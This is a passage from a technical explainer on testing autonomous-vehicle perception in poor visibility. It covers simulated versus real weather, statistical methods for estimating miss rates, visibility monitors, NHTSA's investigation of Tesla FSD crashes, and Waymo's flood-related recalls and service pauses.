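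It is also not enough for a network's outputs on real and generated images to match. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared 96 real images with versions from ten image generators. They used three driving networks: one chose a steering angle, one marked the drivable road and one marked lane lines. To find which parts of an image a network relied on, they looked for the smallest pixel changes that shifted its output by a set amount.

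The similarity between the network's outputs for real and generated images was almost no help in predicting whether it had relied on the same parts of both. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15%), the generated image was convincing and the output was similar, but what the network relied on had shifted greatly by the study's criteria. Those criteria rank the cases against one another, so the 15% is not a general failure rate. The study did not test pedestrian detection or bad weather, but it suggests how a simulator could mislead an assessor. A detector might recognise generated pedestrians by a flaw in how the generator draws them, which real pedestrians don't have.

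Industry engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, had similar doubts and described perception as particularly hard to test in simulation. A simulator good enough to test a vehicle's route planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception.

### Do results carry over to real weather?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested many networks that label every pixel, all trained on the clear-weather street images of the Cityscapes dataset. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with the 15 filters applied at severity level 3 and on the real bad-weather images of *ACDC*, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

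| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Average of all 15 | *ACDC* as a whole | 0.759 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between networks that one score can account for. Scores in artificial snow account for about 75% of the differences in real snow, but scores in artificial fog account for only 12% of those in real fog, which is close to useless for choosing between networks. The brightness filter lightens the image, so its weak result for night is expected.

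The frost filter predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the frost filter and real fog may affect networks in moderately similar ways. Another explanation is that a generally robust network does well against most kinds of image damage, so a filter can predict performance in real weather without resembling it. This would also explain why the average over all 15 filters tracked real performance so well.

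Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. Their result for fog makes that conclusion too broad for an assessor who has to approve driving in fog. Their narrower conclusion, that filters are reliable for "relative analysis", fits the evidence better.

The study covers only simple filters, so a fog filter that uses depth might do better. It also doesn't answer the question for detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger comparison from the same research group, includes 61 detectors and adds a fog filter that uses depth, but it tested the detectors only on artificial images.

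### Why ranking is easier than predicting a miss rate

Suppose three classifiers miss 1%, 2% and 3% of pedestrians in artificial fog, and 5%, 10% and 15% in real fog. The two sets of miss rates have a correlation of 1, and the artificial test ranks the classifiers correctly. But if the requirement is a miss rate of at most 3%, all three pass the artificial test even though none meets the requirement in real fog.

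The correlation between classifiers' scores in simulated and real weather does not change if the simulator multiplies every score by the same factor or adds the same amount to each. A simulator whose errors affect all classifiers alike is therefore enough to rank them, but predicting a miss rate requires one that makes images as hard to classify as real weather does.

Even a ranking can be wrong if one maker trained its classifier on artificial fog from the program used in the test. That classifier may have learned to handle the program's particular haze, giving it an advantage over other classifiers that it would lose in real fog. An assessor should therefore ask which programs produced the training images and test with a different one.

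### Checking a simulator against a small real sample

The most informative check compares the same scene in real and artificial weather. On a test track, a crew can photograph a dummy in clear air and again in natural fog, then add artificial fog of the same visibility to the clear picture. A fog chamber allows the same comparison at short distances. *ACDC* is less suitable because its clear and foggy images show the same places but different people.

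It is not enough for the two miss rates to match. The table compares two hypothetical simulators with the same 100 real encounters. The classifier misses 12 pedestrians in those encounters and 12 in each simulator.

| | Missed in both | Missed only in reality | Missed only in simulation | Missed in neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 86 | 0.81 |
| Simulator B | 3 | 9 | 9 | 79 | 0.15 |

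In simulator A, the classifier misses mostly the same pedestrians as on the road. In simulator B, it misses the right number, but probably by luck, and the simulated miss rate could be badly wrong in slightly thicker fog.

If the simulator is informative, a tester can use it to get more from a small real sample. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with a standard statistical method called control variates:

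corrected estimate = real average + β × (simulated average over extra encounters − simulated average over paired encounters)

Suppose a classifier misses 12% of pedestrians in 100 real encounters and 6% in simulated copies of the same encounters. In 10,000 extra simulated encounters, it misses 8%, so the original 100 were slightly easier than average. With β = 1, the corrected estimate is 12% + (8% − 6%) = 14%. The miss rate in simulation is much too low, but this does not invalidate the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

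The weight β depends on how closely the simulated results follow the real ones. Setting β to 1 gives the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies to robots.

With a well-chosen β and a very large number of simulated encounters, the tester needs only 1 − ρ² times as many real encounters to reach the same precision as without a simulator, where ρ is the correlation across encounters. That is about 34% as many with simulator A and 98% as many with simulator B, so B barely reduces the real testing needed. In tests on driving systems and a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found that the method consistently gave less uncertain estimates than real samples alone.

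This method works less well when misses are very rare. If the true miss rate is 1%, 100 pairs will contain about one miss, which is too few to estimate a correlation. If they contain none, the usual calculation wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes and known failures need separate work. For a low limit such as 0.1%, simulation therefore cannot yet replace the long run of real encounters that the zero-failure bound requires. The extra simulated encounters must also have the same mix of distances, clothing and fog as the real ones.

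### Mapping where a detector fails

A classifier's capability boundary separates the conditions in which it meets a stated requirement from those in which it does not. Li and colleagues developed a method called ALONSO to find this boundary with few tests. They started with 7,481 labelled images from KITTI, a public collection of German road scenes, and varied only the artificial weather, so differences in traffic could not affect the comparison.

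Each kind of weather has nine levels of intensity, from 0 to 1. Visibility is about 50 metres in fog at full intensity and about 100 metres at 0.5. For rain and falling snow, the software fixes the position of the particles in each scene, so a higher level adds particles without moving the existing ones. Each test applies one combination of levels to all the images and runs the detector on them.

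The score for each test is called F1:

F1 = 2 × objects found ÷ (2 × objects found + false alarms + misses)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds nothing. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 vehicles and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 120 ÷ (120 + 20 + 40), or about 0.67. Another detector that finds 75 and raises 50 false alarms gets the same score, although it misses 25 vehicles instead of 40.

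Li and colleagues required an F1 of at least 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached on the clear images. A detector with no false alarms could meet this requirement while missing just over half the vehicles. This threshold is reasonable for comparing detectors but far too lenient for approving one. The tests also cover only vehicles, so they provide no direct evidence about pedestrians.

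### How ALONSO chooses the next test

With three kinds of weather, there are 729 combinations. ALONSO tests 11 of them first: the centre, the eight corners and two chosen at random. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smooth surface from a few measured points. The fitted surface provides an estimated F1 for every untested combination, along with a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty. Estimates are more certain for combinations close to a tested one, because similar weather usually produces similar scores.

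ALONSO uses the estimate and its standard deviation to calculate the probability *p* that the detector would meet the requirement. It measures the remaining doubt as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when passing and failing are equally likely. It then selects the test expected to most reduce the total doubt over all untested combinations.

Li and colleagues give an example that uses only fog and low light, in 81 combinations. After seven tests of the detector YOLO11s, its estimated F1 at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875 was 0.658, with a standard deviation of 0.078. This was barely above the passing threshold of 0.65, so the chance of passing was only 54%. Testing this combination would remove about 0.25 of uncertainty there and was expected to remove another 1.28 at other combinations. The measured F1 was 0.643, so the detector narrowly failed.

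For the fifteenth test, ALONSO chose fog 0.375 at the same low light over a combination with a more uncertain result, because this test would reveal more about the other combinations. It gave an F1 of 0.668, a narrow pass. The boundary between passing and failing at this level of darkness therefore lies between the two fog levels tested, at an intensity of about 0.465, or a visibility of roughly 107 metres. This gives testers a specific range of visibility in which to collect real images.

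ALONSO stops when no more than 10% of all combinations are ambiguous after each of three consecutive updates. A combination is ambiguous if the detector has not been tested on it and the 90% range for its estimated score includes 0.65.

### What the searches found

YOLO11s, the detector described in the first section, scored best of the three in clear weather but was the only one to fail with fog at 0.5 and low light at full intensity. The differences there were small, with YOLO11s scoring 0.643, Faster R-CNN 0.663 and RT-DETR-L 0.667. YOLO11s was still the best detector over most of the range. It passed at 769 combinations where Faster R-CNN failed, and failed at only 28 where Faster R-CNN passed.

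To check ALONSO's predictions, Li and colleagues also ran all 729 tests for each detector and each group of three kinds of weather. In 19 cases, the detector passed at some combinations and failed at others. They ran ALONSO ten times on each of these cases, with different random starting tests, for 190 runs. It stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 runs, it met the target of wrongly passing at most 5% of the failing combinations and wrongly failing at most 5% of the passing ones. Choosing combinations at random, with the same stopping rule and a maximum of 128 tests, met the target in 44 runs.

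In the two unsuccessful runs, Faster R-CNN failed at only 6 and 13 of the 729 combinations. ALONSO wrongly passed one failing combination in each run, or 17% and 8% of the failures. When a detector fails at fewer than 20 combinations, a single mistake breaks the 5% limit. Any search can easily miss such small regions, and they can still matter if a vehicle often encounters that weather. A user who has not run all 729 tests also cannot tell whether their own run was unsuccessful. Adding tests in the most common conditions would be sensible, even where ALONSO's confidence is already high.

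The saving in computer time may not matter much. If each test uses all 7,481 images and the detector processes 100 images a second, 729 tests take about 15 hours and 69 take less than an hour and a half. The method would be more valuable where each test is slow or expensive, for example in a detailed 3D simulation or a fog chamber.

To estimate risk from a map of combinations, an assessor also has to weight each combination by how often it occurs in driving. YOLO11s met the requirement at 72% of the 4,201 combinations that Li and colleagues measured across all kinds of weather, but that figure can't be read as the share of driving in which it works, because the grid gives thick fog on a dark night as much space as light rain, which is far more common.

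### Reusing a boundary

Every new detector needs its own tests. Using another detector's boundary gave an error of 34.50%, compared with 0.95% using the detector's own. Li and colleagues did better by moving a shared boundary up or down to suit each detector. But even with three times as many measurements, this method's error was 5.22%, because such a shift cannot represent a detector that handles fog well but darkness badly.

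They then tried to predict the boundary for a single new image. A large pretrained network, DINOv2, converts a clear image into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. A smaller network uses those numbers to predict F1 in each kind of weather, and the software adjusts the prediction with results from similar images from the same drive. Without any test on the new image, the method predicted correctly whether the detector would pass in 77.76% of conditions. Four tests on that image, one of them in clear weather, raised this to 81.95%. Using only the average for the drive gave 66.00%.

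These results are too weak to rely on for approval. After the four tests, the method still passed 16% of the conditions in which the detector failed. Single images are also hard to predict because each contains few vehicles. In three successive images from one drive, with light fog and slightly reduced light, YOLO11s found two of four vehicles, then one, then two again. Its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and then returned to 0.67, so missing one more vehicle was enough to turn a pass into a failure.

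Some of the accuracy probably comes from images taken moments apart. Li and colleagues tested a simpler method that copies the results of the most similar image on the drive. It was wrong in 24% of cases when they held out images at random. When they held out a continuous stretch of road, which removed the neighbouring images, it was wrong in 39%, no better than the average for the drive. A new road is likely to be harder still. Li and colleagues leave open whether their boundaries hold in natural weather on new routes.

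### Estimating a rare risk with importance sampling

ALONSO finds where a detector fails. Importance sampling estimates how often failures would happen in ordinary driving, without simulating huge numbers of ordinary encounters. The tester deliberately includes more of the dangerous conditions, then gives each encounter a weight that corrects for this:

weight = condition's share of real encounters ÷ its share of the test

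The estimated miss rate is the total weight of the missed encounters divided by the number of encounters tested. In the invented fleet from the first section, 0.2% of encounters happen in dense fog, and the miss rate is 30% in fog and 0.1% elsewhere. A tester could simulate 2,000 encounters for this fleet and give each a 50% chance of fog.

| Condition | Weight | Expected encounters | Expected misses | Weighted misses |
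|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 0.2% ÷ 50% = 0.004 | 1,000 | 300 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary | 99.8% ÷ 50% = 1.996 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 |

The weighted misses add up to 3.2, and dividing by 2,000 gives 0.16%, the correct overall miss rate. Misses in fog make up an estimated 0.06% of all encounters, and the typical error of that estimate is about 5% of its value. A random test would need about 600,000 encounters to measure it as precisely, because only about four in every 2,000 would be in fog.

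The estimate for ordinary conditions is imprecise because the test is expected to produce only one miss in them. It could easily produce none or two by chance, and each ordinary miss counts nearly 500 times as much as a miss in fog. The tester could make the estimate more precise by giving ordinary encounters a larger share of the test.

In this example, the tester already knows that fog is dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which searches for dangerous conditions automatically. The software runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones and makes similar situations more likely in the next batch. After several rounds, it applies the weights to estimate how often dangerous events occur. In simulated motorway traffic, this method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. For a driving system that used camera images, 50,000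 simulations with the method gave an estimated 5.9 near-collisions per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8. The same number of random simulations gave 11.3, with a standard error of 4.6. The gain is useful but modest. The experiment varied the behaviour and starting positions of the other vehicles, not the weather.

The result also depends on how accurately the tester knows how often each condition occurs. If the tester assumed that dense fog made up 0.2% of encounters when the true figure was 0.01%, the fog part of the estimate would be 20 times too high. The weights also cannot correct errors in the simulator. If it makes pedestrians in fog too easy to recognise, the estimate will be too low however carefully the tester chooses the encounters.

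### When the search misses a kind of failure

A second kind of failure that the tester does not know about is more dangerous, because the test results may not show it. Arief and colleagues prove this for a simple case that is easy to apply to lighting. Suppose the brightness of road scenes follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a classifier fails when a scene is more than 3 standard deviations darker than average or more than 2.5 standard deviations brighter. With these invented limits, it fails in 0.76% of scenes, mostly because they are too bright.

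A tester who knows only about the failures in dark scenes centres the test on scenes 3 standard deviations darker than average. Almost certainly, none of 10,000 simulated scenes will then be bright enough to cause the other kind of failure. The test still looks thorough, because about half the scenes produce a failure. The weighted estimate is about 0.135%, less than a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent error of only about 2%. Running the same test for longer would probably make the tester more confident in this wrong estimate.

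Arief and colleagues address this by learning the whole failing region from a first batch of tests and drawing its outline generously, so that the final estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Their guarantee assumes that if the system fails in one condition, it also fails in any more extreme one. This is plausible for fog, which becomes steadily harder to see through as it thickens. It is less safe for rain, since the earlier study of rendered rain found that detection worsened erratically as the rain grew heavier. A simpler precaution is to sample some test conditions at random from the whole operational design domain. A surprising failure in that sample shows that the search missed something, although a small sample may contain no such failure.

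### Finding failures without estimating their rate

Engineers who want to improve a classifier may need only examples of failure, however unlikely. Searching for them is called falsification. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the use of falsification on a commercial automated trucking system. In simulation, two search methods found rare failures where random testing found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which could help engineers find the cause.

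The number of failures such a search finds is a poor measure of risk. If software finds 50 collisions in 100 simulations, the true collision rate could still be one in a million, because the software chose those simulations for their danger. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise object that falsification does not account for how likely each failure is. Engineers then have no basis for deciding which failures to fix first.

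A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the search program may not have tried the conditions that cause them, or the simulator may lack the effect responsible, such as water on the lens. An assessor cannot substitute 299 simulations selected by the program for the 299 encounters in the zero-failure calculation, because those encounters have to come from the mix of conditions the vehicle will meet. When a search does find a failure, testers can recreate the conditions on a track or in a fog chamber to see whether the real camera and classifier fail too.

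## Checking whether the vehicle notices that it cannot see

Every classifier fails in some conditions, and testing will not find all of them. The vehicle therefore needs to detect, while driving, when its sensors no longer give a clear enough view. This is called degradation detection, and the program that does it is called a monitor. A good monitor lets the vehicle warn its driver, slow down or stop before it reaches a pedestrian it would fail to detect. Even if the maker excludes dense fog from the operational design domain, a car without a monitor may still drive into it at full speed.

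### Ways to detect poor visibility

The vehicle first tries to clear the view. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and a shorter exposure with some bright lights. The monitor has to detect the conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, which is how NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility.

The simplest checks measure the quality of the image. Software can count saturated pixels, measure sharpness, or look for a patch that stays the same while the car moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. It can also estimate visibility in fog. Suppose lane markings differ from the road by 60 brightness levels at a distance of 20 metres and by 18 levels at 40 metres. The extra 20 metres of fog let through 18 ÷ 60, or 30%, of the contrast, so:

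fog density = ln(60 ÷ 18) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.06 per metre

visibility ≈ 3 ÷ 0.06 = 50 metres

This works only on roads with markings, and only if the paint is equally fresh at both distances. Simple checks also raise false alerts. A white lorry that fills the view has little contrast, and so does an empty country road at night.

Another method is to detect unfamiliar images. A monitor compares a network's numerical description of the current image with its descriptions of the training images, and raises an alert if the current one is far from all of them. This can catch conditions for which nobody wrote a check, such as falling ash from a wildfire. But it could also raise an alert for a carnival float in bright sunshine, which is easy to see. And if the training images include plenty of thick fog, the monitor may not raise an alert even when fog completely hides a pedestrian. The classifier's own confidence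 scores can't replace the monitor, because the classifier doesn't produce a score for a person it fails to detect.

A vehicle with several sensors can compare their readings. If radar detects something solid 60 metres ahead and the camera image shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing two cameras with overlapping views can reveal dirt or glare, but fog affects both alike. Even a single camera provides a clue if a car it was tracking disappears without turning off the road. Comparing sensors does not show which one is right, and it cannot reveal a pedestrian that all of them miss.

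Weather data from outside the car can provide a warning before the view deteriorates. Waymo temporarily withdrew its driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Software can also calculate from the time, place and direction of travel whether the next turn will point the camera at a low sun. But forecasts cover wide areas and don't include anything as local as the dust behind a particular lorry.

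### How far the car travels before it brakes

An alert is useful only if it comes early enough. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres every second. If the monitor needs one second to detect fog and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, the car covers about 102 metres before braking starts. The table adds the braking distance at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is a hard stop on a dry road.

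| Speed | Monitor detects fog (1 s) | Driver reacts (2.5 s) | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 13 m | 34 m | 13 m | 60 m |
| 45 mph | 20 m | 50 m | 29 m | 99 m |
| 65 mph | 29 m | 73 m | 60 m | 162 m |

A monitor has to react to the fog itself rather than wait for the classifier to have trouble with a particular object. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a stopped car 162 metres away keeps less than 1% of its contrast, so a vehicle travelling at 65 mph would pass the last point at which a warning could come in time before the classifier had detected the car.

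Using 2.5 seconds means assuming that the driver is awake and watching the road. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, raised doubts about this assumption in a 2025 email to Tesla. She expressed concern that a feature would promote the company's driver-assistance system to drowsy drivers and encourage people to rely on it too much.

If the car brakes automatically as soon as the monitor detects fog, it avoids the 73 metres it would travel while a driver reacted, and stops from 65 mph in 89 metres. It can also slow down without stopping. At 45 mph, the total stopping distance is just under 100 metres, even with a driver's reaction time included. A full stop in a traffic lane is riskier because a following driver may not see the car in the fog, so the car needs somewhere safe to pull in. The operator can avoid this problem by withdrawing the car from service before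 the weather arrives. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it has to slow down, stop or stay off the road.

### Why most alerts can be false

Poor visibility is rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise more false alerts than correct ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose visibility is poor for 0.3% of driving time, and a monitor raises an alert in 95% of the minutes with poor visibility (its sensitivity) and in 1% of the clear minutes. Over 100,000 minutes of driving, it would raise 285 correct alerts and 997 false ones.

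| Visibility | Minutes of driving | Minutes with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 300 | 285 |
| Clear | 99,700 | 997 |
| Together | 100,000 | 1,282 |

Only 285 of the 1,282 alerts are correct, or about 22%. In general:

share of alerts that are correct = *sq* ÷ (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *q* is the share of time with poor visibility and *f* is the false-alert rate in clear conditions. A driver would get a false alert about every 100 minutes and a correct one about every six hours, and might well learn to ignore both. For 90% of alerts to be correct, the false-alert rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%.

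Engineers can reduce false alerts by raising the monitor's alert threshold, but this also makes it miss more fog. If a higher threshold cut the false-alert rate to 0.1% and the sensitivity to 70%, about 68% of alerts would be correct, but the monitor would miss 90 of the 300 minutes of poor visibility instead of 15.

Adding weather data may be a better solution. Suppose a forecast service reports a risk of fog for 3% of driving time, and 90% of the minutes with poor visibility fall within that time. Visibility is poor in 9% of the minutes covered by a fog warning, and about 90% of the original monitor's alerts in those minutes would be correct. The other 10% of poor visibility, such as from sudden glare or dust, is not forecast, so the monitor has to keep running at other times, perhaps with a higher threshold.

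A false alert is a nuisance if it only displays a message, but it can cause a rear-end collision if it makes the vehicle brake hard. NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This suggests that a maker can accept some unnecessary slowing in exchange for earlier responses to real fog, though the case concerned braking in general rather than monitors.

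### Why a monitor is hard to test

False alerts are easy to measure because every clear day provides data, but sensitivity is much harder to measure because poor visibility is rare. The thousand hours of driving in the example include only three hours of poor visibility, which may come from just a few patches of fog. The zero-failure formula requires 59 independent episodes without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of episodes. An hour in one fog bank counts as one episode, and fog, glare and dust each need a separate test.

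A maker will therefore usually know its false-alert rate far better than its sensitivity, which biases development toward higher alert thresholds. Engineers who raise the threshold see complaints about needless alerts fall within days, but may not see the increase in missed alerts until the next foggy season.

Testers also have to decide when an alert is due. The monitor should respond whenever the classifier cannot meet its requirement at the car's current speed. A label such as "foggy" is too coarse for this, because in the table above a visibility of 150 metres is ample at 30 mph but too short at 65 mph. To apply the rule, testers must already know the classifier's capability boundary, and finding it takes the same scarce images of fog and glare. Artificial fog would solve the labelling problem, but it can mislead a monitor as easily as a classifier.

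A monitor with high overall sensitivity can still fail in the same encounters as the classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of pedestrians in dense fog and the monitor has a sensitivity of 95%. If their failures are independent, the classifier misses a pedestrian without any alert in 1.5% of encounters. But both programs may use the same camera image, so the same problem with the image could cause both to fail. If the monitor raises an alert for only 60% of the pedestrians that the classifier misses, 12% of encounters end in a miss without an alert. An assessor therefore needs the monitor's results for the encounters in which the classifier misses a pedestrian, which are even rarer than encounters with pedestrians in dense fog.

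### Tesla's late and missing alerts

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added a monitor for poor visibility to its cars through a software update.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, all with FSD in use. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, 2026) describes the victim as a 71-year-old woman who had got out to help direct traffic after an earlier accident on an Arizona highway in November 2023.

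Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that NHTSA upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall. The investigation then covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one other injury. According to the article, NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

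At 65 mph, an alert one second before impact leaves the driver 29 metres, less than half the distance needed to react. Even a supervising driver needs an alert, because a person can see fog or glare but not how much they impair the camera. A sun visor that protects the driver's eyes does nothing for a camera behind the windscreen, and a car that keeps driving smoothly gives the impression that all is well. NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that avoiding the hazard was up to them.

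Tesla began to develop an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but an earlier alert does not guarantee that the driver would have braked in time. Nine crashes are also too few to estimate the benefit well, since even if they were typical, the true share of crashes that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one. When it upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had six more recent incidents to examine.

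The real number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes involving FSD consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Much as in testing, finding crashes in poor visibility requires visibility labels, and a monitor that failed to detect fog will not have labelled it.

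In 2024 Tesla also made the alert less noticeable by changing the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removing the chime. Frequent false alerts are one possible reason, but a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, can easily miss a silent message.

Tesla says that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports. The company also says that it has updated its camera hardware and improved its software. In April 2025, it told investors that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means that the network uses the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed image, it could preserve detail lost in the conversion to 256 brightness levels, but it could not recover anything from a saturated pixel. Tesla's public statements also weaken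 its argument about attentive drivers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight.

The investigation has not yet determined whether the monitor is defective. In June 2026, Tesla settled with the family of the woman who died, on undisclosed terms. NHTSA demanded more test data in July, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's 24 questions. The case still appeared to be open on 5 December 2026, when an AI-written Chinese article, 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), described the argument about radar as unresolved.

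### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The main argument for radar and lidar is that they fail in different conditions from a camera. In the tests by Brödermann and colleagues, extra sensors helped more at night than in fog. Radar gives only a coarse picture, but it works in fog and is good at detecting vehicles. This matters because in every further crash that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

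A second sensor also gives the monitor something to compare with the camera. A monitor that has to judge the quality of camera images from the images alone may not be able to tell an empty road from one where glare hides the traffic.

People inside Tesla apparently saw some of these advantages. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no satisfactory radar existed. Tesla has also given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects to the decision to remove radar. The document's title does not show what Tesla tested or how large the benefit was.

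Musk's main argument for using only cameras, that conflicting sensors confuse the system, has some merit. Suppose a camera misses 30% of pedestrians in fog and a radar misses 10%, and their failures are unrelated. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only 3% of pedestrians, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both do, most false alarms disappear, but it misses 37%, more than the camera would alone. An extra sensor therefore helps only if the software combines the results well. Tesla fitted its own high-resolution radar to some Model S and Model X cars but later dropped it, according to 试驾备忘录, on the grounds that it added more noise than useful information.

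Better software can also extract much more from a camera. SAM3's large lead over YOLOv8 on the foggy highway suggests that a camera-only system may have plenty of room to improve before it needs another sensor. The argument is weaker for unlit roads, where both models did badly. Tesla's FSD version 15, released in November 2026, adjusts speed differently in bad weather. Musk endorsed one owner's favourable account of driving in fog, but a single account is too little to show that the change works.

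Cameras also used to have a cost advantage, but lidar has become much cheaper. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar costs on the order of a thousand yuan in China and that cars priced around 100,000 yuan have begun to include it.

The evidence on balance favours adding a second kind of sensor, more clearly at night than in fog, and perhaps most of all as a check on the camera. It does not show that a camera-only system must be unsafe. None of these sources compares the same cars with and without radar over enough encounters to measure a difference in miss rate, and the Tesla crashes involved both a camera-only system and a poor monitor. An assessor can avoid the dispute by holding every system, whatever its sensors, to the same limits for misses and late alerts in each condition bin.

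### When the car detects the danger and drives on

More sensors do not help if the car responds badly to what they detect. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The car detected the hazard in time to slow down, so a test of recognition alone would count this as a success. The fault was in the decision that followed, because on faster roads Waymo's software could respond to possible flooding by slowing without stopping. A miss rate would not expose such a fault, so a test has to record, for each encounter, both whether the vehicle recognised the hazard and whether it then acted safely.

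The two are harder to separate when recognition is uncertain. A camera or lidar can detect the surface of the water but not necessarily its depth, so the car has to choose without knowing whether the road is passable. It should stop if:

probability that the water is too deep > cost of an unnecessary stop ÷ cost of driving into deep water

If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop (an invented ratio), the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 1%. A car that stops only when deep water is more likely than not will drive into many floods it had correctly flagged as possible.

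Waymo recalled all 3,791 affected fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems in its driverless cars, but it had not yet corrected the decision. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could operate, to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that a permanent remedy was still under development.

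The restriction kept the cars away from some floods, but it depended on Waymo knowing where floods were likely. On 20 May, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta during a storm. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that the car got stuck and that the storm held up at least one more. Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It paused service in Texas based only on the forecast.

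### What restriction costs

A car that stops in time can still block other traffic. Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, and *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the street's few passable lanes. This was a better decision for the passengers than the one in April, but it obstructed everyone behind the car, including any ambulance. A safe response also has to include a way out, such as turning round early or asking a remote operator for help.

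Waymo had followed the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service at about 11 a.m., after one car had begun blocking traffic and the flood had disabled another elsewhere in the city. The following week, it stopped all Bay Area rides before the next storms arrived, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing severe forecasts, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause had no end date, Barmann wrote in *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026), and it began in Thanksgiving week, when many people travel.

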